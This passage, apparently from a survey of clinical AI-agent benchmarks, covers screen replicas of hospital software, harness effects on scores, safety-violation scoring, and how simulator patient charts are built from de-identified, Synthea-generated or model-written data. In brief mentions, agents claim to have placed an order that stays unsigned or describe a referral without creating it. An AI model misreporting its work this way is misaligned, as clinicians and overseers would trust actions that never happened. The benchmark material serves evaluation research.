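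The last test used edited charts of 74 real patients from the de-identified MIMIC-IV demonstration data. Agents did not have to find a visit first, and the instructions always explained how to search and cite. In half the runs, the instructions also gave the full rules on which statuses support or refute a claim. With these rules, strict success rose from 62.7% to 97.1% for Luna and from 62.5% to 99.2% for Terra. Out of 148 "insufficient evidence" cases, Luna went from labeling 1 correctly to labeling all of them correctly, and Terra went from none to all.

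This suggests that the models could classify the evidence once they had the complete rules. But the benchmark uses the same rules for scoring, so the test measured how well the models follow those rules, not how well they would read another hospital's charts. Two clinicians labelled 24 other cases, and one matched the benchmark on 22 and the other on all 24, which gives some assurance that the rules are sensible.

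### Do helpful tools measure the tools?

One objection to curated tools and explanatory notes is that they do part of the agent's work, so a high score may reflect the builders' skill more than the model's. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes an extreme case in which the software around the model made the decisions that mattered. Seven different models submitted byte-for-byte identical outputs, so their scores could not distinguish them.

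The effect is usually smaller. Wang and colleagues ran five open-weight models in five harnesses on 107 medical tasks. On average, the choice of model accounted for 58% of the variation in scores, the harness for 12%, the fit between particular models and harnesses for another 12%, and differences between repeated runs for the rest. On questions about long patient histories, the harness and its fit with the model together accounted for 40%. Much of that variation came from whether the agent delivered an answer at all. The models were fairly small and the harnesses differed in more than their tools, so these figures give only a rough idea of how much tools matter.

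There is good reason to give an agent the tools it will have at work, but not better ones. No hospital will run a model without tools, and making the model write database queries by hand could test a skill it will never need. But if a simulator's search tool translates local codes automatically and the hospital's does not, the score will be too high for that hospital, even if the comparison between models is fair.

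Even when models have the same tools, which one scores higher can depend on the documentation they are given. In Cuturrufo and colleagues' replication, which used the same patients and tools for both comparisons, Luna was about two points ahead of Terra without the note about finished visits, and Terra was more than 31 points ahead with it. A hospital choosing between the two models would need to test them with its own documentation, including any notes on visit status.

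## Replicas of the screens clinicians use

A screen replica is a simulator with working copies of the windows, menus and forms that hospital staff use. An agent that works by clicking and typing must find the order form itself, because it has no `order_medication` function to call.

Bedi, Welch and colleagues (2026), in *HealthAdminBench*, let agents see the screen either as a picture or as a description of the page's elements. An agent that works from screenshots has to give the position of each click in pixels, while one that works from the page structure refers to each element by a fixed name. Entering the dose in the potassium task might look like this in their notation, with invented positions and names:

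```
From a screenshot:          click_coord(412, 305)
                            type_text("30")
From the page structure:    fill("potassium-dose", "30")
```

An agent given the page structure can select a field by name instead of having to work out where to click, and the name also indicates what the field is for. Agents generally did better this way. But real record systems and insurer portals rarely expose such clean, stable names, so Bedi and colleagues used only screenshots in their main experiment.

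### What a screen adds to a test

HealthRex lists several things a user must do when working through an interface: find the right tab, read scanned reports, notice a result that was never flagged, and sign an order instead of leaving it as a draft. In the potassium task, an agent could type the correct dose, click "Save" and report that it had ordered the drug, even though the order was still unsigned. An agent that uses FHIR sets the order's status in the request, so it can't confuse two similar buttons.

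Agents that work through screens also have to move documents between applications. Some tasks in HealthAdminBench require an agent to download a clinical note from the record system and attach it to a form on an insurer's website. Bedi and colleagues found that agents often avoided downloading and uploading files, even though they had actions for both.

The drawback of testing agents on screens is that they can fail for reasons unrelated to medicine. In one *MedCUA-Bench* trial, GPT-5.4 had to open a patient's chart in OpenEMR, the open-source record system. It sensibly tried to use the search box at the top of the page, but its clicks kept missing the input field, and it reached the 30-step limit without opening the chart.

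Fara-7B and UI-TARS-7B-DPO, two small models trained to operate computers, never got as far as clicking and scored zero on all 432 tasks. Yu and colleagues explain that models like these replied in the format they had learned in training rather than the one the harness required. *OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark covering several operating systems, also describes computer-use agents as sensitive to platform conventions and action formats.

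### Why builders copy commercial software

Yu and colleagues explain that real clinical systems are regulated, licensed and proprietary, and that privacy, security and certification constraints prevent researchers from packaging them for public tests. Bedi and colleagues likewise describe the administrative systems they copied as proprietary and not publicly accessible. Testing agents on replicas instead leaves room for doubt about how closely the copy matches the hospital's actual software.

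A replica can reproduce how a product works without using vendor code, screenshots or trademarked branding. Yu and colleagues reconstructed 15 scenarios this way, taking menu structures, terminology and required fields from manuals and descriptions of clinical work.

Researchers needed replicas of clinical screens before there were AI agents to test. *A simple electronic medical record system designed for research* (2022) presents an open-source program for laboratory studies of how clinicians look for information. The program shows vital signs, drugs and test results over time, but it implements only the display functions of a record system, so it lacks the order form that the potassium task requires.

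Researchers inside a hospital may also be able to use a practice version of its record system. The University of Arkansas for Medical Sciences describes its own in *Electronic Medical Records Training Resource Developed for Students, Researchers*. Students can order tests and write notes in it without risk to patients. Previously they had to use a second product or open-source software, neither of which matched what they would use at work.

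A hospital could test an agent in a practice system like this if its vendor contract allows it, although the system would probably not include the insurers' websites. Outside researchers could not download the system to repeat the test, so licensing is a bigger obstacle to public benchmarks than to a hospital's private tests.

### HealthAdminBench

Bedi and colleagues modelled the benchmark's record system on Epic, a major commercial EHR, its two insurer portals on Anthem's and Availity's, and its fax system on RightFax. They based the designs on more than 100 hours of watching staff at work. The forms check for required fields and enforce some of the insurers' rules. All the patients are synthetic.

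The 135 tasks include 60 on prior authorization, 60 on denied claims and appeals, and 15 on orders for home medical equipment. In some of the harder equipment tasks, a document is missing or invalid, and the agent must stop instead of sending the fax. Two experts in hospital billing reviewed 40 of the tasks. They mostly corrected terminology and added missing checks, and Bedi and colleagues then applied these changes to similar tasks.

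An agent completes a task only if it passes every check, and each task has about 13 checks. The table shows results from spring 2026, all with screenshots. The overall percentages follow from the results for each type of task.

| Model and how it operated the screen | All tasks | Prior authorization | Denials and appeals | Equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's own tools | 36.3% | 38.3% | 25.0% | 73.3% |
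| GPT-5.4, OpenAI's own tools | 26.7% | 26.7% | 18.3% | 60.0% |
| Kimi K2.5, shared harness | 15.6% | 18.3% | 13.3% | 13.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, shared harness | 14.8% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 0.0% |
| Qwen 3.5, shared harness | 13.3% | 16.7% | 5.0% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, shared harness | 11.9% | 23.3% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4, shared harness | 5.9% | 6.7% | 3.3% | 13.3% |

Claude Opus 4.6 completed 20 tasks in the shared harness and 49 with its developer's computer-use tools. The same switch took GPT-5.4 from 8 tasks to 36. The choice of tools even affected results on the checks of clinical reasoning, such as whether the agent noticed that a diagnosis did not match the requested procedure. GPT-5.4 passed 22.3% of these checks in the shared harness and 77.0% with OpenAI's tools.

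The model had the same medical knowledge both times, so the lower figure badly underestimates its clinical judgement. Clicking may not explain the whole difference, because the developers' tools may also help an agent keep track of earlier steps. In the shared harness, agents typically saw only their most recent steps. They could keep notes in a scratch space but often didn't write down details they needed later.

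GPT-5.4 with OpenAI's tools passed 82.8% of the individual checks, more than any other agent, but it completed fewer tasks than Claude because its mistakes were spread over more tasks.

Training on the replica can raise a model's score considerably. Bedi and colleagues trained Qwen 3.5 on 100 of the tasks and tested it on the other 35, using the page structure instead of screenshots. After training, it completed 14 of the 35 test tasks (40%), up from about six, and beat Claude Opus 4.6 by more than 14 percentage points. The test tasks used the same four applications as the training tasks, so the model may have learned those particular screens, and the gain might not carry over to another hospital's software.

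Several co-authors work for Kinetic Systems, which develops training environments and evaluations for AI labs. They volunteered their time for the study, but the company has a commercial interest in the finding that this kind of training works.

The replica leaves out login security checks, CAPTCHAs, and session timeouts. Its layout and policies also stay fixed, while those of real portals change. An agent that completed every task in the replica could still fail to log in to a real insurer's portal.

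### MedCUA-Bench

*MedCUA-Bench* covers patient care rather than the paperwork in HealthAdminBench, from emergency triage and dispensing drugs to infusion pumps, ECGs and ultrasound. Two practising physicians guided the design. Each of the 18 scenarios has 12 tasks, and each task comes with two levels of instruction, for a total of 432 task versions.

The "intent" version gives only the goal, as a senior clinician might. In one task, the goal is to find James Wilson in the record system and open his chart. The "step" version lists the actions: log in, click the magnifier icon, type "Wilson" in the last-name field, click "Search", choose the row with his date of birth and confirm that the right page has loaded. Both versions have the same starting screen and grading.

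| Model | Intent | Step | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 51.9% | 56.5% | +4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 50.9% | 54.2% | +3.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.1% | 47.7% | +4.6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 28.2% | 33.3% | +5.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 18.5% | 13.9% | −4.6 |

Detailed instructions helped GPT-5.4 complete 122 of the 216 tasks instead of 112. It failed the other 94 despite having the procedure, which supports Yu and colleagues' view that strong models often know the plan but cannot carry it out. They suspect that weaker models such as Qwen2.5-VL-32B did worse with the detailed instructions because they had to read a longer text while working out where to click. Each model attempted each task only once, so chance may explain part of any one difference, but the four strongest models all improved.

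Comparing the two levels separates knowing a procedure from carrying it out, but much of that procedure involves no medical judgement, so the gap between the levels does not measure clinical reasoning. The extra text for James Wilson, for example, explains where to find the software's search function. In one of the triage tasks, even the intent version lists every vital sign, so the agent only has to find the form and copy the numbers.

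Skill at clicking also varies with the test. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed only 4.6% of the tasks in *MedCUA-Bench*, which Yu and colleagues attribute to inaccurate clicks. But in HealthAdminBench, where it also worked from screenshots, it passed 87.8% of the form-filling checks, compared with 36.7% for GPT-5.4 in the same harness. Gemini's low score on *MedCUA-Bench* may therefore reflect how it worked with that benchmark's harness and screens more than a general inability to use software.

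### People and the 30-step limit

One trained operator attempted 24 of the medium and hard tasks and completed 20 (83.3%, 95% interval 64% to 93%). Yu and colleagues compare this with GPT-5.4's 54.2% on the whole benchmark, which also includes easy tasks. GPT-5.4 completed 48% of the medium tasks and 25% of the hard tasks in the reconstructed scenarios, so the gap on tasks of similar difficulty is probably wider than the 29 points they report.

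The agents scored at most 8.3% in OpenEMR. The operator worked only in reconstructed scenarios, so there is no human score for OpenEMR, and it is hard to tell how much of the poor performance came from the agents and how much from the tasks.

GPT-5.4 ran out of steps on 43.3% of the tasks. Yu and colleagues argue that the limit is not the main problem, because 99% of successful runs took fewer than 30 steps. That figure is weak evidence, since no agent could take more than 30. Stronger evidence is that half of the successful runs took seven steps or fewer. But six of the operator's 24 runs took more than 30 actions, and at least two of those succeeded. In most of its failed runs, GPT-5.4 was still trying new actions when it ran out of steps, so a higher limit might have let it complete a few more tasks.

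The scores from both benchmarks are also several months old. In September, *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reported that computer-use agents had recently surpassed human performance on many standard benchmarks, although their speed and cost still held back adoption. Current agents would probably do better on clinical screens too.

### Five kinds of unsafe action

An agent can complete a task and still do something dangerous along the way. *MedCUA-Bench* checks for problems in five areas:

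- Patient identity, such as acting on the wrong patient's chart.
- Data accuracy, such as entering a heart rate that nobody could survive without confirming it.
- Information fidelity, such as reporting a negative test as positive.
- Record integrity, such as submitting the same record twice.
- Workflow safety, such as giving a drug before a colleague has added a required signature.

The agent earns 1 point for completing a task and loses 1 for each critical violation, 0.3 for each major one and 0.05 for each minor one. Completing a task with one major violation therefore earns 0.7, which does not count as a success. The total cannot fall below −1. A critical violation also ends the trial.

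In 9,936 trials with 23 models, the program recorded no critical violations, 53 major ones and 15 minor ones. Yu and colleagues warn against reading this as evidence of safety, because most agents got stuck before reaching a screen where they could do harm.

The real applications accounted for only three of the 18 scenarios but 51 of the 53 major violations, with 15 in OpenEMR and 36 in the medical image viewer OHIF. The reconstructed screens therefore gave researchers almost no serious errors to study. Yu and colleagues say that models in the real applications occasionally made confident wrong entries instead of running out of time.

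### SimEHR

HealthRex criticizes earlier screen-based tests for using reconstructions made for particular tasks, or software that doesn't look or behave much like hospital systems. It argues that open-source record systems don't solve this problem, because they differ significantly from the commercial ones that dominate hospital care.

HealthRex released a preview of its own replica, *SimEHR*, in late 2026. It models the layout and interactions common to commercial record systems, with areas for reviewing charts, results, orders, notes and patient messages. Practising physicians helped HealthRex refine the chart's organization over several rounds. Their involvement makes a realistic layout more likely, but the best evidence would come from running the same agents in both *SimEHR* and a commercial system.

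Researchers can load their own charts into *SimEHR* as plain data files and change its screens to suit a study. This makes it more flexible than the other two replicas for a hospital that wants to reproduce its own layout. The preview includes a demonstration task and two recorded agent sessions. HealthRex plans to add PhysicianBench-UI, a benchmark of long clinical tasks written by physicians, and a module that turns a hospital's own data into tasks.

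### Should an agent use the same software as a person?

HealthRex argues that it should, and that tests should reflect this. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers improve what benchmarks measure.
2. Physicians do their work through a single interface, and its layout shapes every step and captures their clinical decision-making.
3. Most tests give the model information that is already gathered and cleanly formatted, so they never measure what the interface demands.
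4. An agent in medicine should do the work the way a person does it, in the same software.
5. A score from clean data or a simplified interface therefore says little about what the agent would do with a real chart.

The claims that benchmarks influence developers and that layouts influence physicians are plausible. The claim that tests give agents ready-made information is true of exam questions and written case descriptions, but HealthRex also applies it to tests that use an API. In *PhysicianBench*, agents had to search for the records themselves, and they sometimes described a referral without creating it, which is much like leaving an order unsigned. Tests without screens can therefore measure some of the same weaknesses as tests with them.

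The conclusion depends most on the claim that agents should use the same software as people, but many deployed agents may never use a screen. ASCO AI in Oncology's *New EHR Connection Allows Clinicians to Query Patient Charts Through ChatGPT* (2026) reports that OpenAI has introduced connections that let clinicians access patient records without leaving ChatGPT for Healthcare. If an assistant gets its data through such a connection, testing it on a screen would add errors it could never make at work, such as missing a search box.

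Other agents do use screens. YesPress' *Beacon Health* (2026), a promotional profile of a start-up, describes agents that log into Epic and other record systems and click through them as an employee would. According to the profile, a group of practices with about 40,000 patients uses these agents. Bedi and colleagues also point out that administrative work often runs through older systems without APIs, which an agent can only use through the screen.

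An API may give an agent less information than a person would have. At Keio University Hospital, for example, the tools could not fetch patients' sex and age. Such gaps are a good reason to test an agent with the hospital's actual API, but not on a screen it will never use. The argument for screen-based tests is convincing for agents such as Beacon Health's, but it does not show that every clinical agent needs one.

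Researchers could measure how much using the screen affects agents' performance by giving the same agents the same tasks through the screen and through tools. *MCPWorld* (2025) allows this comparison outside medicine, with 201 tasks in 10 desktop applications that agents can operate through the screen, MCP tools or both. PhysicianBench-UI would allow a similar comparison for clinical work if it reuses the tasks from *PhysicianBench*.

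## How patient charts are made for a simulator

A new record server or screen replica has no patients in it, so its builders have to supply the charts. There are three main kinds:

- A de-identified chart belongs to a real patient, but someone has removed or altered the identifying details.
- A rule-generated chart comes from a program that simulates a person's life and illnesses using fixed probabilities.
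- A model-written chart is the work of a language model, which invents a patient to fit a particular case.

Rule-generated and model-written charts are both synthetic, because the patient never existed.

### Stanford's records in MedAgentBench

Jiang and colleagues took their 100 charts from STARR, Stanford's research warehouse of de-identified records. The warehouse holds no names, record numbers, phone numbers or addresses, and it shifts the dates separately for each patient. If a patient had potassium tests on Monday 3 March and Wednesday 5 March, a 40-day shift would move them to 12 and 14 April. The two-day gap, which a doctor would need to judge how fast the level is changing, would stay the same, but the first test would fall on a Saturday instead of a Monday.

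Jiang and colleagues invented the identifying details for the simulator's patients. Each record number is an S followed by seven random digits, the format Stanford Hospital uses. The names, phone numbers and addresses come from Faker, a program that generates fake personal details.

They then copied the last five years of certain entries and left out some of the rest:

| Entries | Number in the 100 charts | What they left out |
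|---|---|---|
| Lab results and vital signs | 563,426 | All but six types of vital sign |
| Procedure orders | 124,969 | Orders without a billing code or description |
| Diagnoses | 74,821 | Any without a name, code or start date |
| Drug orders | 21,991 | Drugs to take only as needed |

An order for an as-needed drug doesn't show that the patient ever took it. Removing these orders brings the medication list closer to what patients received, but an agent checking for painkillers could then miss one that a nurse was free to give. *MedAgentBench* also leaves out diagnoses without codes, which an agent in a hospital would have to handle, and its charts have no clinical notes.

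### Further changes in PhysicianBench

Liu and colleagues used the same warehouse but altered the charts much more. They added random noise to lab values, vital signs and imaging measurements, with limits based on each test's normal range. They randomly dropped some diagnoses, drugs and procedures and inserted plausible but irrelevant ones, so that an agent could not guess the condition from the structure of the record. They generated new identities with Faker. Language models running inside Stanford's secure network removed the identifiers listed in US privacy rules from the notes and rewrote each note in a different style with the same clinical meaning.

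Changes to a chart can spoil a task. If noise raised a potassium level from 3.2 to 3.5, the patient would no longer need a replacement dose. If the program dropped a diagnosis of kidney disease, a dangerous dose might look safe. Physicians therefore checked the values, dates and findings cited in each solution against the altered chart. A review took about 20 minutes, and tasks needed at least two rounds on average.

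This protects the facts that the answer depends on better than it protects the rest of the chart. The 69-year-old woman's chart lists a glucose level of 113.76 and a liver enzyme level of 42.63. Laboratories usually report both as whole numbers, so the decimals probably come from the noise. Some of her 47 diagnoses may also be ones the real patient never had.

### MIMIC-IV in FHIR form

Researchers outside a hospital can start from MIMIC-IV, a de-identified database from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Its demonstration version covers 100 intensive-care patients and is open to anyone, according to Verily's (2025) account of the origins of *FHIR-AgentBench*. *MIMIC-IV Clinical Database Demo on FHIR* provides this demonstration data in FHIR format. It was created because existing FHIR datasets were mostly synthetic and covered few types of resource.

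Converting MIMIC records to FHIR changes their format but keeps many of the hospital's conventions, including its local codes. An agent in *FHIR-AgentBench* missed the local code for respiratory rate. The reading in that case was dated 2133 because MIMIC shifts its dates into the future.

### Disease modules in Synthea

Synthea is an open-source patient generator from MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government. According to MITRE's *Synthea Synthetic Data Overview*, it uses census figures for a region to create people with a realistic race, sex and target age. It then simulates each person separately from birth until death or the present day, passing them through disease modules. Synthea has more than 90 of these modules, built from published statistics and care guidelines without any real patient's data.

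A module is a state machine, like the list of case statuses in *χ-Bench*, except that random numbers decide some of the moves. The small one below concerns a ruptured appendix. Its layout follows Synthea's *Generic Module Framework*, and the probabilities are invented:

```
"Initial": {"type": "Initial",
  "distributed_transition": [
    {"distribution": 0.08, "transition": "Wait"},
    {"distribution": 0.92, "transition": "Terminal"}]},
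"Wait": {"type": "Delay",
  "range": {"low": 10, "high": 70, "unit": "years"},
  "direct_transition": "Rupture"},
"Rupture": {"type": "ConditionOnset",
  "target_encounter": "ED_Visit",
  "codes": [{"system": "SNOMED-CT", "code": "47693006",
    "display": "Rupture of appendix"}],
  "direct_transition": "Stay_Home"},
"Stay_Home": {"type": "Delay",
  "exact": {"quantity": 1, "unit": "days"},
  "direct_transition": "ED_Visit"},
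"ED_Visit": {"type": "Encounter",
  "encounter_class": "emergency",
  "reason": "Rupture",
  "codes": [{"system": "SNOMED-CT", "code": "50849002",
    "display": "Emergency Room Admission"}],
  "direct_transition": "End_Visit"},
"End_Visit": {"type": "EncounterEnd",
  "direct_transition": "Terminal"},
"Terminal": {"type": "Terminal"}
```

A man born on 25 March 1947 might pass through it like this:

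1. At birth, the program draws a random number. It has an 8% chance of sending him to "Wait", and it does.
2. The program picks a waiting time between 10 and 70 years, in his case 66 years and 119 days. Synthea normally advances seven days at a time, but when a delay ends between two steps it goes back to the exact moment.
3. On 22 July 2013 his appendix ruptures. Nothing enters his chart, because the condition has to wait for the visit named as its target.
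4. A day later he goes to the emergency department. The program looks for unrecorded conditions assigned to this visit, finds the rupture and adds the diagnosis.
5. The visit ends, and so does the module.

About 80 of every 1,000 simulated people take the branch to "Wait", though some of them die of something else first. Only when the simulation is over does Synthea translate the history into FHIR. The diagnosis would look roughly like this, shortened and with invented identifiers:

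```
{
  "resourceType": "Condition",
  "code": {"coding": [{"code": "47693006",
    "display": "Rupture of appendix"}]},
  "subject": {"reference": "Patient/S1000043"},
  "encounter": {"reference": "Encounter/812"},
  "recordedDate": "2013-07-23"
}
```

For a ruptured appendix, the chart gives the date of the diagnosis but not the date of the rupture. The gap between onset and diagnosis can be much longer for a slower disease. A module can leave a condition off the chart until the patient's next routine check-up, which may be up to three years away, and some conditions are never recorded.

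The module that MITRE distributes is more detailed. *Synthea Synthetic Patient Generation* (Hall, 2019) follows a man with the same date of birth through it. On 23 July 2013 he has an emergency admission, a blood test and an appendectomy, and he leaves hospital four days later with "History of appendectomy" in his chart. Other modules include probabilities for treatment as well as disease. In the leukaemia module, a state quoted in the online discussion *Custom Module execution* gives patients a preventive antibiotic with a default probability of 0.2638.

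Rane (2026), in *Medblocks × HiGHmed*, argues that Synthea's charts are better than a language model's because every entry exists only if a simulated event produced it. A language model writes what records usually look like, so nothing makes it leave a gap between the start of a disease and its diagnosis. This is an advantage, but it guarantees only that the chart agrees with the module. The German research consortium HiGHmed wanted test records that were valid FHIR but medically impossible, so Medblocks wrote modules to produce them, and Synthea simulated a male patient's pregnancy without rejecting it. Wiedekopf et al. write that expert-built models almost guarantee realistic records, provided that the models are correct. The next section examines how well these charts meet that demanding condition.

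### Charts written by a language model in χ-Bench

Chen and colleagues' program first chose how a case should end, for example with the insurer approving the request. Claude Opus 4.7 then used the relevant workflow and handbook section to write a case that would lead to that ending. It wrote the specification of the chart, the clinic's request or the patient's personality, and the grading rubric.

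In one task, the insurer should approve an overnight sleep study for a 52-year-old man. The policy has nine criteria, so the chart needs evidence for each. One criterion requires symptoms for at least 30 days, and a doctor's note records 18 months of symptoms. Another requires a sleepiness score of at least 10, and the score in the chart is 14. A builder could change that score to 8 to make a version that the insurer should refuse.

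Every required fact in the chart and every line of the rubric had to point to a section of the policy or to an item in a standard nursing framework. The program rejected any candidate without these citations, and the rest had to pass three automatic gates:

1. Every expected action and rubric line leads to a source that exists.
2. The chart and the rubric support each other, and the chart does not state the chosen path word for word.
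3. A reference solution runs in the simulator, reaches a single valid end state and has a suitable level of difficulty.

A candidate that failed either of the first two checks went back to the model with an explanation, up to three times. One that failed the trial run was discarded. This process reduced 523 candidates to 172.

Licensed clinicians, paid $55 an hour, then reviewed and edited the remaining candidates. Chart authors worked without seeing the answers, because a chart that echoed the rubric's wording would let an agent pass by copying phrases. The reviewers also checked whether a real reviewer would ever see such a case, and scanned each one for leftover personal data, since a language model can repeat details from its training data even when the patient is invented. Candidates that failed either check twice were dropped. Chen and colleagues balanced the final 75 tasks by difficulty,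 diagnosis, and starting and ending points.

The blinding is limited because the same model had already produced both the chart specification and the rubric for each candidate. The two may share assumptions that rewording would not remove. Claude models also took the top three places in the benchmark. They may be better at the work, but the study does not rule out that they find charts by another Claude model easier to read.

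### Is a real chart with altered values synthetic?

Liu and colleagues say in their paper that *PhysicianBench* uses "real patient records", but on their project website they describe the contents of each server as "a realistic synthetic patient record". Both descriptions refer to the same data.

The word "synthetic" is defensible, because after all the changes nobody has that combination of name, lab values, diagnoses and notes. Other writers also use the word broadly. *Synthetic data in health care*, a review, applies it to the output of MDClone, a commercial service that converts real records into statistically similar ones. Buczak, Babin and Moniz (2010), in *Data-driven approach for creating synthetic electronic medical records*, invented patients and gave them patterns of care found in real records of similar illnesses.

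Each chart in *PhysicianBench* still reflects one person's illness, including which diseases occur together and how they develop over the years. Liu and colleagues present this as an advantage over fully synthetic records. It also means someone who knew the patient might recognize the history, though this is unlikely. A chart is synthetic when no one person's history determines it, so these are best described as heavily altered de-identified charts. By that test, one of Buczak and colleagues' charts would be borderline if it closely followed one real patient's care.

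If the charts are called "synthetic," an ethics committee might approve their use without asking who could be recognized in them. A researcher who sees them described as "real" might use them to study how often two abnormal results occur together, and would partly be measuring the added noise.

### Comparing the three kinds

| | De-identified | Rule-generated | Model-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Someone might recognize a patient | No patient to recognize | The model might repeat personal details from its training |
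| Known ground truth | What staff recorded and concluded | Everything that happened in the simulation | The chosen ending and the facts that lead to it |
| Rare cases | Only those in the sample | Any disease with a module | Any case the builders can describe |
| Cost | Access, alteration and expert review | Very little with existing modules | Model use and expert review |
| Permission to publish | Depends on the hospital | No restrictions | Depends on any real documents included |

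Hall notes that people have re-identified anonymized records. Shifting the dates in a chart gives limited protection because the intervals between events stay the same. A neighbour who knows that a man broke his hip eleven months after having his appendix removed could still recognise his chart by that interval. Changing the interval or dropping the hip fracture would hide him better, but it would also make the chart less like the one his doctor saw.

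Synthetic charts have the clearest ground truth for questions of fact. When a diagnosis is missing from a real chart, the patient may be healthy or the disease may not have been found, while Synthea's simulation contains the answer. Builders can also change one fact at a time in a synthetic chart, as in *PatientFlowSynth*. De-identified charts are the stronger choice for testing clinical reasoning, despite the privacy risk, because they can come with a specialist's written answer, as the consultations behind *PhysicianBench* did. A Synthea module cannot show what a specialist would recommend for an unusual patient.

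Rare diseases are hard to find in a small sample of real patients. If one patient in 1,000 has a certain disease, the chance that a random sample of 100 includes at least one is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 10%. Synthea can produce as many patients with the disease as a builder wants, once someone has written a module for it. *Generation of a Realistic Synthetic Laryngeal Cancer Cohort for AI Applications* cites earlier work that used Synthea for lung cancer. NHS England advises module authors to begin by drawing a flow diagram of the official care guideline, with every condition that could change the patient's path. The criteria in the US government's *Synthetic Data Challenge Factsheet* (2022) also include reliable figures on how common a disease is, which may not exist for the rarest ones. A language model can write a rare case without those figures, although experts then have less to check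 it against.

Rane recommends using language models to draft Synthea modules for clinicians to review, rather than to write the charts directly. An error in a module would affect every patient who passes through it, but experts would have to correct only one document.

Hall says Synthea takes less than an hour to set up, but Wiedekopf et al. consider expert-built models much more laborious to create than generators trained on real records. *χ-Bench* spent about half of its budget on model use, including testing the agents, and the rest on human work. Two rounds of review for 100 tasks in *PhysicianBench* took about 67 hours of physicians' time, if each review took the usual 20 minutes.

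De-identified charts can sometimes be published. Jiang and colleagues released theirs in a public container image, and the MIMIC-IV demonstration data is open. But PhysioNet, which distributes MIMIC, requires credentials for at least one larger dataset derived from it. Simulators with invented patients can also include material that can't be republished. The tasks in *χ-Bench* are public, but its handbook contains policies from real institutions and has a licence that forbids redistribution.

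### Choosing the population

Builders also have to decide which patients to include. Jiang and colleagues sampled from patients who had a sodium test ordered in hospital on the morning of 13 November 2023. They chose sodium because hospitals test it often. This choice also suits the tasks, many of which are set at 10:15 that morning and ask about recent results.

Selecting patients this way favours those with long stays. Suppose a hospital admits 20 patients a day, of whom 10 stay for one day and 10 for nine. On any morning it has 10 short-stay patients and 90 long-stay ones. Long stays make up half the admissions but 90% of the patients available for the sample. Requiring a blood test probably skews the sample further towards seriously ill patients. The charts in *MedAgentBench* are full, with an average of about 7,850 entries per patient.

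Laboratories usually measure sodium and potassium together, so most of these patients probably also had a new potassium result. An agent that does well on them has been tested on few patients whose last result is a year old, though such patients are common in clinics. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that Stanford's patients do not represent the general population, but even a sample from Stanford's own outpatient clinics would have looked very different from this one.

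With Synthea, builders can set the population directly. SyntheticMass contains more than a million simulated residents of Massachusetts. According to *The validity of synthetic clinical data*, its creators used real figures for race, age, income and education, down to the census tract. Brown University's *Synthea Modules Used in the Generation of SyntheticRI 2026* documents a similar project for Rhode Island. A population like this suits a test of screening or routine care. For a hospital test, builders would have to pick out the few people in hospital on the chosen day. To simulate another country, they would also need to change the modules because, as Rane points out, Synthea's patients fall ill at American rates. Synthea also simulates each person's life separately, so no patient can infect another.

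The mix of cases in *χ-Bench* reflects its builders' plan rather than a real caseload. Of the 25 clinic tasks, 8 have everything needed for a complete request, 12 lack adequate documents and 5 lack clinical evidence. The agents' pass rates on these groups were 37.8%, 1.6% and 2.2%, which gives an overall average of (8 × 37.8 + 12 × 1.6 + 5 × 2.2) / 25 = 13.3%. If 80% of a real clinic's requests were complete and the rest were split evenly between the other two groups, the same agents would average 0.8 × 37.8 + 0.1 × 1.6 + 0.1 × 2.2 = 30.6%. Because the mix of cases alone can more than double the score, a clinic should weight the results by its own mix before comparing them with its staff's performance.

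## Where simulated charts differ from real ones

A simulated chart can be valid FHIR and medically plausible, yet give an agent a different task than a real chart would. Each kind of difference can make the task easier or harder.

| What differs | How it can make a task easier | How it can make a task harder |
|---|---|---|
| Missing data | With too few gaps, every search finds a result | With too many, the chart lacks evidence that a clinician would have |
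| Contradictions | Any one source settles the question | A contradiction the builders made by accident has no explanation elsewhere in the chart |
| Copied-forward notes | Every note is up to date | Without repetition, a long-standing problem may appear only once |
| Local codes | The standard code finds every potassium result | An agent tuned to one hospital's codes finds nothing |
| Length | The whole chart fits in the model's context | Short notes leave out details that would settle the case |
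| Combinations of disease | Each illness follows the textbook | Illnesses occur together in ways that medical knowledge would not predict |
| Quality of care | Nobody has missed a treatment, so the agent has nothing to catch | Treatments have no effect, so medical knowledge misleads the agent |
| Demographic gaps | Age, sex and language are always known | Details based on stereotypes point to the wrong conclusion |

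*Synthetic Hospital* (Park, Chen and Dettmers, 2026) combines 5,602 cases from medical exam questions into the charts of 1,268 invented patients. A program carries each diagnosis forward into later notes, so the copied problem lists stay correct. In a real chart, a doctor may paste yesterday's note into today's and leave in the line "potassium low, replacing" after the level has returned to normal. An agent that trusts this line would order a dose the patient no longer needs. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their charts do not explicitly simulate missing data, contradictions or documentation errors. Leaving these out makes grading easier, but it means the charts don't test whether an agent double-checks what it reads.

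The program puts two cases in one chart only if the patients' demographics are compatible and the cases share a diagnosis. Related illnesses therefore often occur together, as they should, but unrelated illnesses probably occur together too rarely.

*Analyzing Medical Research Results Based on Synthetic Data* summarizes an early check of Synthea's patients with type 2 diabetes, which found errors in age at diagnosis, accompanying diseases and survival. According to *PySynthea* (2026), which describes a Python version of the program, Synthea's patients match outside statistics such as census figures, but their characteristics do not combine as they do in any particular real population. This matters for an agent that checks drug interactions, because the drugs in a dangerous pair are often prescribed for two different diseases.

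Synthea also uses few codes. In 2019 it had two for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), while the official quality measure listed 20 from a different coding system. An agent that searched only for Synthea's two codes could find every COPD patient in the simulator but miss many in a hospital.

### The Oracle study

In *Improving the Realism of Synthetic Clinical Benchmarks Under Utility Constraints*, Bazgir, Nasir and colleagues (2026) studied a benchmark at Oracle Health, which makes record systems. The benchmark tests agents on care gaps, which are recommended care that a patient has not had, such as an overdue blood test. The patients came from Synthea. Staff playing clinicians then entered orders and notes for them in a demonstration record system, and the software that processes real clients' data turned the results into rows, each pairing one patient with one quality measure,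 such as a yearly HbA1c test.

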